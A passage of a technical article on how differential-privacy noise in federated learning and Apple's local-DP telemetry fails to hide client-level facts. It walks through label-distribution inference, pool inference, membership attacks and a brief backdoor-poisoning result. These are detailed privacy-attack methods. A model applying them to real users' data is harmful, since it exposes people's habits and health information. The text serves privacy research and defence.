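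After the division by B, the noise has a standard deviation of σC/B in any one direction. If all the gradients in a batch reach the clipping length and point in the same direction, their average still has length C. This shared signal can therefore be up to B/σ times as large as the noise, or 256 times for a batch of 256 records and a noise multiplier of 1.

Real gradients point in partly different directions, so the ratio is usually lower. Suppose the average clipped gradient of the pneumonia records differs from that of the healthy records by C/2. Raising the share of pneumonia cases in a batch by 10 percentage points then moves the average gradient by C/20, which is about 13 times the noise. The noise therefore adds an error of about 0.8 percentage points to an estimate of the pneumonia share. Random sampling of records adds more error than this. If 30% of the hospital's records are pneumonia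 cases, the share in a random batch of 256 has a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

An update like this can look like pure noise. Every weight adds to the length of the noise vector, so in a model with a million weights the vector is about 1,000 times as long as the noise in any one direction. In the example, its length is nearly 4C, while the average gradient is at most C long. But along the one direction that reflects the pneumonia share, the noise is only C/256.

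*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) describes its differential privacy as "at the client level", which suggests much broader protection than the noise provides. Each client clips the gradient of every sample, sums the results and adds Laplace noise. The clients do add the noise, but it limits only what one sample can change, and the paper's formal definition likewise compares datasets that differ in one record. Hiding a whole batch of B samples with the same privacy budget would take B times as much noise. The system also uses secure aggregation, but that protection comes from cryptography, not from the noise.

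### Adding noise to the whole update

The client can instead train in the ordinary way, without clipping individual gradients, and protect only the finished update. If Δ is the change in weights after training, the client shortens it to length C if necessary and adds noise:

$$\tilde\Delta=\Delta\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

The formula resembles the one for DP-SGD, but it doesn't sum over records or divide by B. The noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction, while the signal has a length of at most C. With a noise multiplier of 1, the signal is therefore at most as large as the noise's standard deviation in any one direction, whether the client holds 20 records or 10,000.

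Any two clipped updates are at most 2C apart, even if the datasets behind them have nothing in common. The noise therefore protects every fact about the client's data, including its label distribution, and the client does not have to trust the server. It also protects each record, since changing one record is one way of changing the dataset. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), a systematic review, concludes that local differential privacy in this sense can provide record-level protection, but that record-level differential privacy cannot provide local protection.

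The drawback is that the noise does not shrink as a client gathers more data, only as the server averages over more clients. If K clients each add independent noise, the noise in the average update has a standard deviation of σC/√K. That is σC/100 with 10,000 phones, but σC/2 with the four pump operators. This procedure therefore suits large groups of phones much better than small groups of hospitals or factories.

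Adding noise on the client does not always provide this guarantee, even when the client clips its whole update. In "distributed" differential privacy, each client adds only a fraction of the noise and relies on secure aggregation to hide its update until it is summed with the others. If 100 clients contribute equally to the noise, each adds noise with a tenth of the standard deviation of the total noise. A server that got around secure aggregation would therefore see updates with very little noise. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes the two guarantees for this reason, and *Differentially Private Federated Learning* warns that each separate update is far less protected than under true local differential privacy.

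In the other arrangement that Naseri and colleagues test, the server adds the noise instead, so the clients have to trust it with their clipped updates.

### How signal builds up over steps and rounds

A client running DP-SGD may take many noisy gradient steps in a round, and the update it sends contains their sum. If the gradients point in roughly the same direction at every step, the signal grows by a factor of T over T steps. The noise is fresh at each step and partly cancels, so it grows only by a factor of √T, and the signal-to-noise ratio improves by √T. A server can get the same benefit by adding up the updates it receives over many rounds.

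For example, suppose the hospital uses all 10,000 records at every step, with a noise multiplier of 40, and takes 100 steps. Replacing one record moves the sum of the gradients by at most 2C, while the noise has a standard deviation of 40C. Raising the pneumonia share by 10 percentage points replaces 1,000 records, and if the two groups' average gradients again differ by C/2, the sum moves by 500C. The table compares these signals with what the server would see if the hospital instead added noise to its whole update, with the same noise multiplier, in each of 100 rounds. It gives the signals in standard deviations of the noise, and the last column assumes that they stay the same across all 100 steps or rounds.

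| Where the noise goes | Change that the server tries to detect | Signal after 1 step or round | Signal after 100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DP-SGD | One replaced record | at most 0.05 | at most 0.5 |
| DP-SGD | A 10-point shift in the pneumonia share | 12.5 | 125 |
| Whole update | Any change to the dataset | at most 0.05 | at most 0.5 |

An attacker choosing between two equally likely datasets has about a 60% chance of being right when the signal is half a standard deviation. Each patient still has that much protection after 100 steps of DP-SGD, but the pneumonia share has essentially none, and it had very little after the first step.

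The square-root growth is an upper bound, because the signal tends to fade. As the model fits the client's data better, the gradients of different records increasingly cancel, so later steps reveal less than early ones. The signal's direction can also change. The server has the model it sent out in each round, so it can account for some of these changes.

Composition theorems keep track of the growing risk, but only for the chosen unit. The basic theorem gives the plain sum of the rounds' budgets. The advanced theorem, which Wei and colleagues use, gives a smaller total for T rounds in return for a small extra chance δ′ that the bound fails:

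$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta')}+\varepsilon T\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

The first term grows with √T, as does the signal-to-noise ratio. Wei and colleagues calculate the total privacy budget for 1,000 rounds, with a budget of 0.1 per round and a δ′ of 0.0001. Basic composition gives a total of 100, and advanced composition gives about 24. Even with a total of 24, changing one record could make an output more than 20 billion times as likely.

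Some defences omit this accounting. Naseri and colleagues discuss one, called "weak differential privacy", in which the server adds noise in every round without regard to earlier rounds. In their own experiments they use the moments accountant, which gives a tighter bound on the total privacy loss of DP-SGD than the simple sum does.

To keep the same total privacy budget over 100 times as many steps, a client needs roughly ten times the noise at each step, which keeps one record as hard to detect as before. In the hospital example, the final signal from the pneumonia share is still 250 times as large as the most that one record could produce. Careful accounting stops both signals from growing but does not narrow the gap between them. When the noise covers the whole update, the same accounting limits what the server can learn about the client as a whole, provided it counts every round that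 the client joins.

### The attack on Apple's emoji reports

Apple has used local differential privacy to find out which emoji are popular and which websites cause trouble in its Safari browser. The devices send noisy reports instead of the model updates used in federated learning, but the problem has the same structure. Each phone is a client, each emoji its user types is a record, and the user's preferred skin tone is a client statistic. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, published in 2017, calls the guarantee "event-level", where an event might be a user typing one emoji.

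The reports come from an algorithm named Count Mean Sketch. To report an emoji, the phone first picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. The function assigns each of about 2,600 emoji to one of 1,024 positions, and the phone writes a list of 1,024 bits with a 1 in the assigned position and zeros everywhere else. It then flips each bit with probability

$$\xi=\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon/2}}$$

and sends the list, along with the number of the hash function. The exponent contains ε/2 because two different emoji produce lists that differ in at most two positions, and each position contributes half of the budget.

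For emoji, Apple set the privacy budget at 4, which makes the probability of flipping each bit about 12%. A typical report therefore contains about 120 false 1s, and usually the true 1 as well. Several emoji also share each position, so even a report with no flipped bits would not identify the emoji with certainty.

In *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a series of such reports would still reveal a user's habits. Their attacker sorts the emoji into groups, called pools, and tries to infer which pool the user uses most. For skin tone, there are six pools of 228 emoji each.

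The attacker begins by working out how likely each possible emoji z would have been to produce the report. Since the hash function is known, this only requires counting the positions, h, in which the report differs from the list that z would give without noise. The probability is

$$\Pr[\text{report}\mid z]=\xi^{h}(1-\xi)^{1024-h}$$

An emoji whose position holds a 1 in the report is about 55 times as likely to have produced it as one whose position holds a 0. This is weak evidence when 120 other positions also hold a 1, but it accumulates from one report to the next. The attacker multiplies the evidence from all n reports and scores each group i as follows:

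$$\text{score}(i)\propto\int_0^1\!\!\int_{1/k}^{1}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{z}\Pr[\text{report}_t\mid z]\;\Phi(z\mid i,\gamma,\lambda)\;d\lambda\,d\gamma$$

Here k is the number of groups, and Φ is the probability that a user who prefers group i would pick emoji z. Φ depends on how often the user picks from any of the groups (γ) and what share of those picks comes from the favourite group (λ). The attacker knows neither, so the integrals average over every possible combination of the two. The attacker guesses the group with the highest score, and that group's share of the total score is the attacker's confidence.

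An attacker does much better with a rough estimate of which emoji are popular in general. Gadotti and colleagues let their stronger attacker make this estimate from a million noisy reports by other users. Apple would have such an estimate anyway, because the system is meant to find out which emoji are popular.

Each test simulated 150,000 users. For skin tone, random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The stronger attacker was right for 29% of users after 7 reports and 64% after 180, or about six months at one report a day. The weaker attacker, who knew nothing about popularity, was right for 19% after 7 reports and 31% after 180.

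The confidence scores were accurate, so an attacker could also choose to guess only when the evidence was strong. After 90 reports, the stronger attacker made no mistakes on the 5% of users for whom its confidence scores were highest.

In a second test, the attacker tried to infer a user's political leaning from visits to 60 news websites, sorted into five groups from left to right. The budget was 8 per report, which lowers the flip probability to about 2%. After 90 reports, the attacker was right 91% of the time about users who made a fifth of their visits to news sites and strongly favoured one group. The attacker was right 40% of the time about users with the same interest in news but more varied reading, and 25% of the time, barely better than chance, about those who almost never visited news sites.

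Gadotti and colleagues summarised each test in one number by averaging the attacker's accuracy over all levels of caution, from guessing about everyone to guessing only about the cases they were surest of. The table gives this average for the stronger attacker, next to the result for an attacker who sees the true emoji or websites.

| Reports per user | Skin tone, noisy reports | Skin tone, true data | News leaning, noisy reports | News leaning, true data |
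|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 180 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The noise hid skin tone fairly well for the first week, but it did little to hide news leaning after a month of reports. Under basic composition, 180 emoji reports have a total budget of 720, so the formal guarantee had long since stopped limiting what Apple could learn about the user.

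An earlier evaluation of randomised response on US census data found good protection at privacy budgets as high as 4.8. Gadotti and colleagues point out that the attacker in that work tried to recover a single value from a single report, which is much harder than recovering a habit from many reports.

The simulated users may not resemble real ones, because Gadotti and colleagues spread their habits evenly over the whole possible range, which probably includes more people with strong, consistent preferences than a real population would. They therefore repeated the skin-tone test on emoji from about 18 million real tweets by 42,000 people. Among users who had tweeted at least one emoji that comes in several skin tones, the attacker was right more than half the time, whatever the number of reports. For the fifth of users about whom the attacker was most confident, accuracy rose from 61% after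 7 reports to 82.5% after 180. However, people may use emoji differently in private messages, and the researchers had no real browsing data to check the news result against. They did not try to estimate what share of Apple's users would be vulnerable.

The news result also depends on a disputed privacy budget. The figure of 8 comes from *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, for which Tang and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software. They warned that the total privacy loss per device might have no limit. One edition of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, online in February 2022, gives a budget of 4 for each Safari report. If 4 is correct, the attack on news leaning would need more reports than the experiment suggests.

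The attack's biggest limitation is that the attacker has to know which reports came from the same person. According to Apple's 2017 account, reports carry no device identifiers, and the server discards IP addresses and any link between records. If Apple does this, the attacker has only one report per person. Apple concedes in the overview that many observations from one user could in theory reveal something about that user's activity, and it cites the missing identifiers as a safeguard. Gadotti and colleagues object that local differential privacy is supposed to work without trusting the company. Someone who trusts Apple to delete every link between reports would hardly need the noise, because deleting the links would already protect most people.

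They propose using a smaller privacy budget and capping the number of reports, reusing the same noisy answer instead of drawing a new one, or sending the reports through an intermediary that shuffles them. The first two remedies make the statistics less accurate or slower to reflect changes in behaviour. With shuffling, users have to trust the intermediary not to collude with the company.

Other companies also set their budgets for small units. According to Ted's regularly updated blog page, *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Google discovers new words for its Android keyboard with a local budget of 10 per word and accepts up to 60 words from each user in 60 days. After Google mixes many users' reports, the budget for one word falls to 0.32. Microsoft uses a budget of 1.672 for data on how long people use particular Windows apps, but that budget covers only six hours of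 one user's activity.

Apple still relies on differential privacy, although its recent descriptions contain fewer numbers. Its *Device Analytics & Privacy* notice still named the technique among the company's protections in June 2026. The December 2026 version of Ted's list gives the old budget as 4 a day for emoji and 16 a day for Safari's autoplay data, converted from Apple's per-event figures. In a notice dated 14 September, Apple (2026) states that it may use "privacy preserving techniques" to collect trends from people who share their device analytics, including trends in what they process with Apple Intelligence, its AI features. The same day, Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, reported a new setting that lets users share data to improve Apple's foundation models. Apple's 2025 statement that it did not train those models on users' private data predates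 this setting.

In the most detailed recent account, a post from April 2025, Apple explains how it finds popular prompts for Genmoji, a feature that generates custom emoji. Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a fragment of text, and each device replies with either the truth or a random answer. Apple can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. For longer texts, Apple sends out numerical summaries of synthetic emails, and each device picks the one closest to a sample of its user's recent emails. Apple then uses differential privacy to learn which summaries devices choose most often. As before, the replies carry no identifier that Apple could link to an account. The post doesn't state the privacy budget or how many questions one device may answer. An outsider would need both to judge how much a linked series of replies could reveal.

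## How does a server estimate a client's label distribution from its update?

Each report in Apple's system describes one emoji, so an attacker needs many reports to learn a user's habits. A federated client's update instead combines thousands of records. In a classifier, the update to the last layer depends directly on the share of each class in those records, so an honest-but-curious server can often estimate the client's label distribution from a single update, at least early in training.

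### Why labels show in the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a record i with features eᵢ, the scores and probabilities are

$$q_i = We_i+b, \qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_n e^{q_{in}}}$$

The bias bⱼ is a number that the layer adds to class j's score for every record, whatever its features. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the record's true class, yᵢ:

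$$\ell_i=-\log p_{i,y_i}=-q_{i,y_i}+\log\sum_n e^{q_{in}}$$

Raising bⱼ raises class j's score by the same amount. The first term then falls at a rate of 1 if j is the true class and otherwise stays the same, while the second term rises at a rate of pᵢⱼ. The bias gradient for one record is therefore pᵢⱼ − 1 for the true class and pᵢⱼ for every other class. Averaging over a batch gives

$$g_j=\bar p_j-s_j$$

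where p̄ⱼ is the mean probability that the model predicts for class j and sⱼ is that class's share of the batch.

With a single record, only the true class has a negative entry, so the server can read off the label from the signs.

*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) points out that this trick works only for a gradient computed from one record, and real clients rarely send such gradients. With a larger batch, the server also has to use the sizes of the gradient's entries.

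An untrained model with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1. If 70% of a client's records belong to one class, that class's entry in the bias gradient is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. If the other nine classes share the remaining 30% equally, each has an entry of 0.1 − 0.033, or about 0.067. The client multiplies these entries by its learning rate and subtracts the results from its biases. A server that knows the learning rate can reverse the arithmetic and recover the shares of 70% and 3.3%.

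Researchers have used this relationship to design and justify training methods, as well as for attacks. *Federated Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes a training method that explicitly uses each client's label distribution, and defends this by arguing that the server could work out the distribution from the bias anyway. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses the bias update to choose which clients take part in a round.

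Leaving out the bias would not hide the labels, because the gradient for class j's weights is the average of the same differences, pᵢⱼ − 1 or pᵢⱼ, each multiplied by the record's features. Labels are unusually exposed because every class has its own bias and row of weights, while other properties, such as the patients' ages, have no dedicated parameters.

### What clipping and noise leave behind

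Suppose the client trains with DP-SGD on a batch of 256 records, with a clipping length of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1. Clipping scales each record's gradient across all layers together, so the bias entries shrink by the same factor as the rest. If each record's gradient has a length of 5, the majority class's bias entry shrinks from −0.6 to −0.12, and the other classes' entries from 0.067 to 0.013.

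The noise on each entry has a standard deviation of 1/256, or about 0.004. Replacing one record would move an entry by at most about 0.0008, a fifth of the standard deviation, so the noise hides single records fairly well. But the majority class's entry is about 31 times the standard deviation. The server can estimate the shrinkage by running the untrained model on a few records of its own. Scaling the entry back up gives −0.6 with an error of about 0.02, so the server would estimate the majority class's share at 70%, plus or minus 2 percentage points. Its estimates for the small classes would be much poorer, since an error of 2 points is large relative to a share of 3.3%.

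Much heavier noise would hide the majority class too. A noise multiplier of 16 raises the error for one step to about 31 points. If the client took 100 such steps and the server could account for how the model changed between them, the error would fall back to about 3 points, because the signal builds up over steps as in the hospital example.

Clipping makes the label distribution harder to estimate once the model is partly trained. It shrinks the large gradients of records that the model gets wrong but does not change the small gradients of records that the model already classifies well. The server then has to correct for a different amount of shrinkage in each class.

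### Once the model has learned something

The subtraction is easy for an untrained model because the server knows that p̄ⱼ is about 0.1. In a trained model, p̄ⱼ depends on the client's own records. Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, get around this by grouping the records by true class. Let Sₙⱼ be the average probability that the model wrongly gives to class j when the true class is n. If Nₙ of the B records in a batch belong to class n, the expected bias gradient is

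$$g_j=\frac1B\left(\sum_{n\neq j}N_n S_{nj}-N_j\sum_{n\neq j}S_{jn}\right)$$

The server estimates the error probabilities by running the current model on its own small labelled dataset. It then has one equation for each class and looks for the counts that best fit all the equations.

On untrained models, this method recovered at least 99.6% of the labels in every test in which clients trained for a single local epoch. It recovered fewer as the models improved, about 80% once a model was 80% accurate. A more accurate model has smaller error probabilities, which shrink every term in the equation towards zero, so small disturbances affect the estimate more. Chen and Vikalo did not test their method against noise that clients add for privacy.

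*Decaf* (Dai, Zhou and Fu, 2024) tested a last-layer attack against such noise, and the noise partly worked. The attack first finds the classes that a client has no records of, by looking for outputs whose weights show no positive change. It then trains the global model briefly on the server's own examples of each remaining class and finds the mixture of the resulting updates that best matches the client's update. Without noise, the largest error for any class was consistently below 5 percentage points when the client had records from every class.

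Dai and colleagues set the noise using DP-SGD's noise multiplier, so the protected unit is presumably one record. At reported privacy budgets of 355 and 46, the attack still worked on clients that had every class. It failed at every noise level on clients with missing classes, because random noise produces positive changes where there should be none. The model's accuracy fell from 98.8% without noise to 93.1% at the largest budget, 87.1% at a budget of 1.03 and 58.9% at 0.03.

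This protects against that particular attack, but the protection depends on a weakness in the attack's first step. The test for missing classes treats any positive change, however small, as evidence that a class is present. A server that allowed for the expected size of the noise might do better.

A server can make the label distribution easier to estimate by tampering with the training. In *EC-LDA* (2025), the server shrinks all the model's weights before sending them out, so that the model gives nearly equal probabilities to every class, as an untrained model would. The server restores the proper model after the round. The attack almost perfectly recovered the label distributions of clients in six graph datasets with 4 to 70 classes. However, a client could notice that the model it received had suddenly become useless.

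### Probing the client's model

The model can still reflect a client's label distribution when the gradient is small. If a client trains until its loss stops falling, the bias gradient gⱼ is zero, so p̄ⱼ equals sⱼ. The model's average prediction over the client's data is then exactly the client's label distribution. The server does not have those data, but it can run experiments on the model that the client sent back.

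Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *PPA*, introduced an early attack of this kind, called Preference Profiling, which tries to name the most common class. The server retrains a copy of the client's model on a few examples of one class and measures how far the weights move:

$$S=\frac1\alpha\sum\left|\theta-\theta'\right|$$

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after retraining and α is the learning rate. It repeats this for every class. The weights tend to move least for the client's most common class, because the model already predicts that class well and the differences pᵢⱼ − 1 are small. A second classifier, which the server has trained on shadow models with known majority classes, turns these measurements into a guess.

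The server in this attack departs slightly from honest-but-curious behavior. To make the measurements clearer, it sends the target a model averaged only with the models of clients that have few records from the target's majority class. The target's next round of training then changes the model more. Zhou and colleagues argue that clients would struggle to notice, because they do not see one another's models and some federated systems legitimately send different models to different clients.

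One experiment simulated ten shops, each with 4,000 records from a dataset of products that Chinese consumers often buy. The attack identified the target shop's best-selling category 78% of the time. In another experiment on photographs of faces, it identified a user's most common expression 88% of the time. Both targets were fairly easy, because the most common class led the second most common by about 32 percentage points in the shop's data and 62 points in the user's photographs.

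Zhou and colleagues tested DP-SGD, which protects individual records, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Noise multiplier | Reported ε | MNIST: attack accuracy | MNIST: model accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack accuracy | CIFAR-10: model accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 89% | 90% | 97% | 80% |
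| 0.05 | 96.9 | 86% | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 19.4 | 75% | 81% | 79% | 64% |
| 1 | 4.85 | 24% | 32% | 73% | 62% |
| 4 | 1.21 | 10% | 17% | 57% | 55% |

On MNIST, the noise stopped the attack only at levels that also ruined the model. On CIFAR-10, the attack was still right more than half the time at the highest noise level, which lowered the model's accuracy by 25 points.

Each privacy budget in the table equals √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) divided by the noise multiplier, which is the standard formula for a single noisy release. The budgets therefore appear to ignore both the number of training steps, which increases the total budget, and the random sampling of batches, which reduces it, so the actual guarantees could be quite different.

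*Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the whole label distribution with an attack designed to account for noise.

1. The server estimates how many records the target has. It trains simulated clients of different sizes and looks for one whose gradients are about as long as the target's.
2. It creates many simulated clients of that size, with different label distributions, from its own data.
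3. The simulated clients train on the global model in every round, but the server leaves their updates out of the average.
4. After each round, the server records how accurately each simulated client's model classifies test records from each class.
5. It trains a neural network to infer a client's label distribution from these accuracy records, and then applies the network to the target's record.

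If the target client adds noise, the server adds matching noise to the simulated clients, so the network learns to estimate label distributions despite the noise. The model's accuracy on each class is also hard to hide, because noise that greatly changed it would usually make the model less useful.

Ma and colleagues add up the absolute errors in the estimated class shares. Half of that sum is the proportion of records the estimate puts in the wrong class. For clients with moderately unequal shares, this proportion was about 4% on MNIST and 5% on a dataset of facial expressions, compared with about 5% and 21% for Dai and colleagues' attack.

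| Reported ε | Records put in the wrong class | Model accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 6.3% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 77.3% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 50.5% |

Ma and colleagues call the defence in these tests "local differential privacy", but they do not say whether the privacy budget covers one record or the client's whole update, or whether it covers one round or all of them. If the budget protects only single records, the attack's success is unsurprising. If a total budget of 1 covered everything the client sent, no attacker could have an advantage above 0.46 in telling any two label distributions apart. Ma and colleagues also do not compare the attack with simple guessing, so it is hard to judge how much the server still learned at a budget of 1.

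### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's neighbours as well as its own features. The gradient for one node therefore depends on other nodes, which makes the labels harder to calculate with a formula. *Fed-Listing* trains an attack model instead. The server sets aside 20% of the data and uses it to simulate federations with clients that have equal shares, random shares, missing classes or only one class. It records how each simulated client changes the last layer over 50 rounds and trains a small neural network to predict the client's label distribution from those changes.

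On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers in seven subjects, the attack put about 9% of records in the wrong class when clients had random shares, compared with 24% for random guessing and 40% for a version of Dai and colleagues' attack adapted to graphs. But when clients had papers from only one subject, the error rose to 64%. On Citeseer, another citation network, the error for such clients was 84%, slightly worse than random guessing. *Fed-Listing* lists performance on highly unequal clients among the attack's strengths, but these results do not really support that.

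The comparison with random guessing also makes the attack look more effective than it is on balanced clients. When every Cora client had equal shares of every label, the attack's error was 11% and that of random guessing was 20%. A server that assumed equal shares would have made no error.

*Fed-Listing* tests added noise on Cora in two ways. For the first test, it cites DP-SGD but does not specify whether the guarantee covers a node or something larger. Both the attack and the model generally improved as the privacy budget (ε) grew, though the attack did worse at budgets of 2 and 3. The second test ("noisy gradients") adds noise without computing a privacy guarantee, so it has no ε and no protected unit. The model's accuracy fell from 70% with the lightest noise to 47% with the heaviest. The attack became unreliable only at noise levels near the heaviest, where the model was also failing.

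Ordinary DP-SGD may not protect even a single node in a graph, because changing one node can change the gradients of all its neighbours. The *EC-LDA* experiments used a variant that limits how many other nodes each node can influence. Shrinking the privacy budget made the model less accurate, but the node-level noise barely affected the attack at any budget. *EC-LDA* attributes this to the server adding up all the last-layer weights for a class, which partly cancels the random errors in those weights.

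Adding noise to the labels did reduce the attack's accuracy, because the server recovered the distribution of the noisy labels very precisely instead of the true one. If the client changes labels at random and the server knows how often, the server could correct for much of the distortion, as it can with randomised response. The experiment did not include that correction, so its results may overstate how well label noise protects the client's label distribution.

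### Predictions instead of updates

In federated distillation, clients send predictions to the server instead of weights or gradients. Each client trains its own model and uses it to classify records from a public dataset. The server combines the clients' predictions and returns the result for every client to learn from.

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, show that the predictions are enough to estimate a client's label distribution. The server chooses public records evenly from all classes and averages the probabilities that the target's model gives them:

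$$\hat s=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\text{softmax}(z(x))$$

where D is the set of chosen records and z(x) is the model's list of scores for record x. This works because a classifier tends to favour classes that were common in its training data, even when it sees something else. In one demonstration, cats and trucks were over-represented in the training set. When the model saw pictures of horses, its average probabilities were 0.57 for horse, 0.22 for cat and 0.07 for truck, higher than for any other class.

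The server does not need to simulate clients or break the protocol, because it already chooses the public records. Shi and colleagues tested the attack on three distillation systems with ten clients each. On CIFAR-10, with very unequal class shares, the largest error for any class averaged between 14 and 18 percentage points, compared with 57 points for randomly generated shares. The estimates were rough but usually put the classes in the right order.

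One of the three systems, FedMD, leaked less than the others on some datasets. Its clients first train on the public data, which seems to make their models fit their private data less closely. On a dataset of shopping records with very unequal shares, the largest error averaged 32 points for FedMD and 15 to 17 for the other two systems.

Shi and colleagues also had clients train with DP-SGD, which protects individual records. They measured the attack's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the estimated and true label distributions are identical. The lightest noise, with a privacy budget above 10,000, raised the divergence from 0.03 to 0.07 and cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 49%. The heaviest noise, with a budget of 231, raised the divergence to 0.10 and cut accuracy to 21%.

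Each client in the test had nearly equal shares of the classes, so assuming exactly equal shares would have given an average divergence of only about 0.045. Even the lightest noise made the attack worse than this guess, which uses no predictions. The formal guarantee cannot explain this, since a privacy budget above 10,000 guarantees practically no protection. The noise probably biased each model's predictions toward random classes by more than the small differences between the classes' shares. The same noise might hide much less about a client that had mostly one class.

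### What makes the attacks less accurate

Attacks reveal little about a client whose labels are spread evenly across classes. Preference Profiling becomes unreliable when the two largest classes are close in size, because the weights move about equally far for both. Methods that estimate every class's share can still be accurate for balanced clients, but so is simply assuming equal shares. In Ma and colleagues' test on nearly balanced MNIST clients, their attack put 2.2% of records in the wrong class, compared with about 2.5% if they had assumed equal shares.

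Dividing data more unevenly among clients can make the attack harder. Chen and Vikalo varied how unevenly they divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients. Their own method recovered between 93% and 96% of labels throughout, but an earlier method's recovery rate fell from 82% for fairly balanced clients to 45% for the most unequal ones.

Many local steps make it harder to calculate the labels from an update. The server has only the models from before and after local training, so it has to estimate how the error probabilities changed in between. When clients trained for ten local epochs instead of one, the accuracy of Chen and Vikalo's method on untrained models fell from nearly 100% to between 90% and 100%, depending on the dataset and model.

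Attacks that probe the finished model are less sensitive to the amount of local training. Preference Profiling was right 88% of the time when clients trained for one epoch and 87% when they trained for 20. In federated distillation, more training helped the attacker. Raising the number of local epochs from two to six cut the divergence between the estimated and true distributions from 0.15 to 0.09, because the models fit their clients' data more closely.

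The estimate's accuracy also depends on the stage of training. Dai and colleagues' attack was most accurate around the third round, then slowly got worse as the global model learned from everyone's data and each client changed it less. But the server can save early updates, so this decline does not protect a client whose label distribution the server has already estimated.

The server's own data matters most for attacks that have to train a classifier. Preference Profiling was right about facial expressions 86% of the time with 150 examples per class and 67.5% of the time with 20, still well above the 14% expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues needed only two examples per class, and Chen and Vikalo's method lost at most about 3 percentage points when they cut the examples from 100 per class to five. These two methods use the examples only to estimate a few unknown quantities, rather than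 to learn the whole relationship between updates and labels.

Some methods use no examples. In 2022, Ramakrishna and Dán proposed one that relies on changes in the bias, but *Exploiting Label Skews in Federated Learning with Model Concatenation* (2023) cautions that the method's assumptions are less likely to hold in realistic conditions.

In most of these experiments, the server has examples from the same dataset as the clients' records, which a real server may not have. When *Fed-Listing* replaced these examples with an artificial graph, the error for clients with random shares rose from 9% to 15% on Cora and from 11% to 36% on a network of computer products. With the artificial graph, the attack did worse than random guessing for Cora clients with a missing class. The distillation attack was less affected by unfamiliar data, remaining about as accurate on very unequal CIFAR-10 clients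 when the public pictures came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

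## Which attacks does record-level noise stop, and which does it leave working?

Attacks on a client's label distribution often still work despite record-level noise. The noise is meant to protect individual records, so a fair test should also measure how well it does that. In a study by Naseri and colleagues, when clients trained with DP-SGD, the success of attacks that try to detect a single record fell most of the way to random guessing, but an attack that tries to infer a property of many records was barely affected.

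### Looking for one record

In the membership attack used in these tests, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr published in 2019, the attacker alters the shared model so that it does worse on a target record, then watches the next updates. If a client has the record, its training quickly undoes the damage and the gradient for that record drops sharply; otherwise, the gradient changes little. In the strongest version, the attacker is a dishonest server that also stops sending the target client the averaged model, so the client's own model keeps more traces of its data.

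Naseri and colleagues divided each of three datasets equally among four clients: CIFAR100 (60,000 small photographs in 100 classes), Purchase100 (197,324 shopping records) and Texas100 (67,330 hospital discharge records). The clients trained with DP-SGD at a privacy budget of 8.6. Active attackers interfere with training, while passive ones only observe it. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

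| | CIFAR100 | Purchase100 | Texas100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active server | 91% → 53% | 82% → 62% | 71% → 59% |
| Passive server | 84% → 58% | 71% → 51% | 65% → 55% |
| Active client | 75% → 55% | 68% → 54% | 66% → 58% |
| Passive client | 73% → 52% | 65% → 58% | 62% → 56% |
| Accuracy of the model itself | 82% → 68% | 84% → 65% | 56% → 48% |

Every attack became less accurate, but some more so than others. The active server's attack was still 62% accurate on shopping records. The models also lost 8 to 19 percentage points of accuracy.

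The formal guarantee is too weak to explain these results, since a privacy budget of 8.6 allows an attacker to be right up to 99.98% of the time. A stronger attack than the one tested might therefore succeed much more often. Some of the protection probably came from reduced overfitting, which membership attacks exploit.

Naseri and colleagues also had the server add the noise, with a privacy budget of 5.8 for each client's whole contribution. Attacks by other clients were then right 52% to 58% of the time. They did not test attacks by the server, because this arrangement requires clients to trust it. Limiting the length of each client's update without adding noise had almost no effect. On CIFAR100, it lowered the accuracy of the passive client's attack from 73% to 72%.

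DP-SGD also weakened backdoor attacks, in which a malicious client trains the shared model to misclassify inputs that carry a hidden mark. In a test on handwritten digits with 2,400 clients, a privacy budget of 3 cut the backdoor's success rate from 88% to 10%, but the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. This protection depends on the attacker adding noise too. When only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor was more effective than with no noise.

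### Looking for a property of many records

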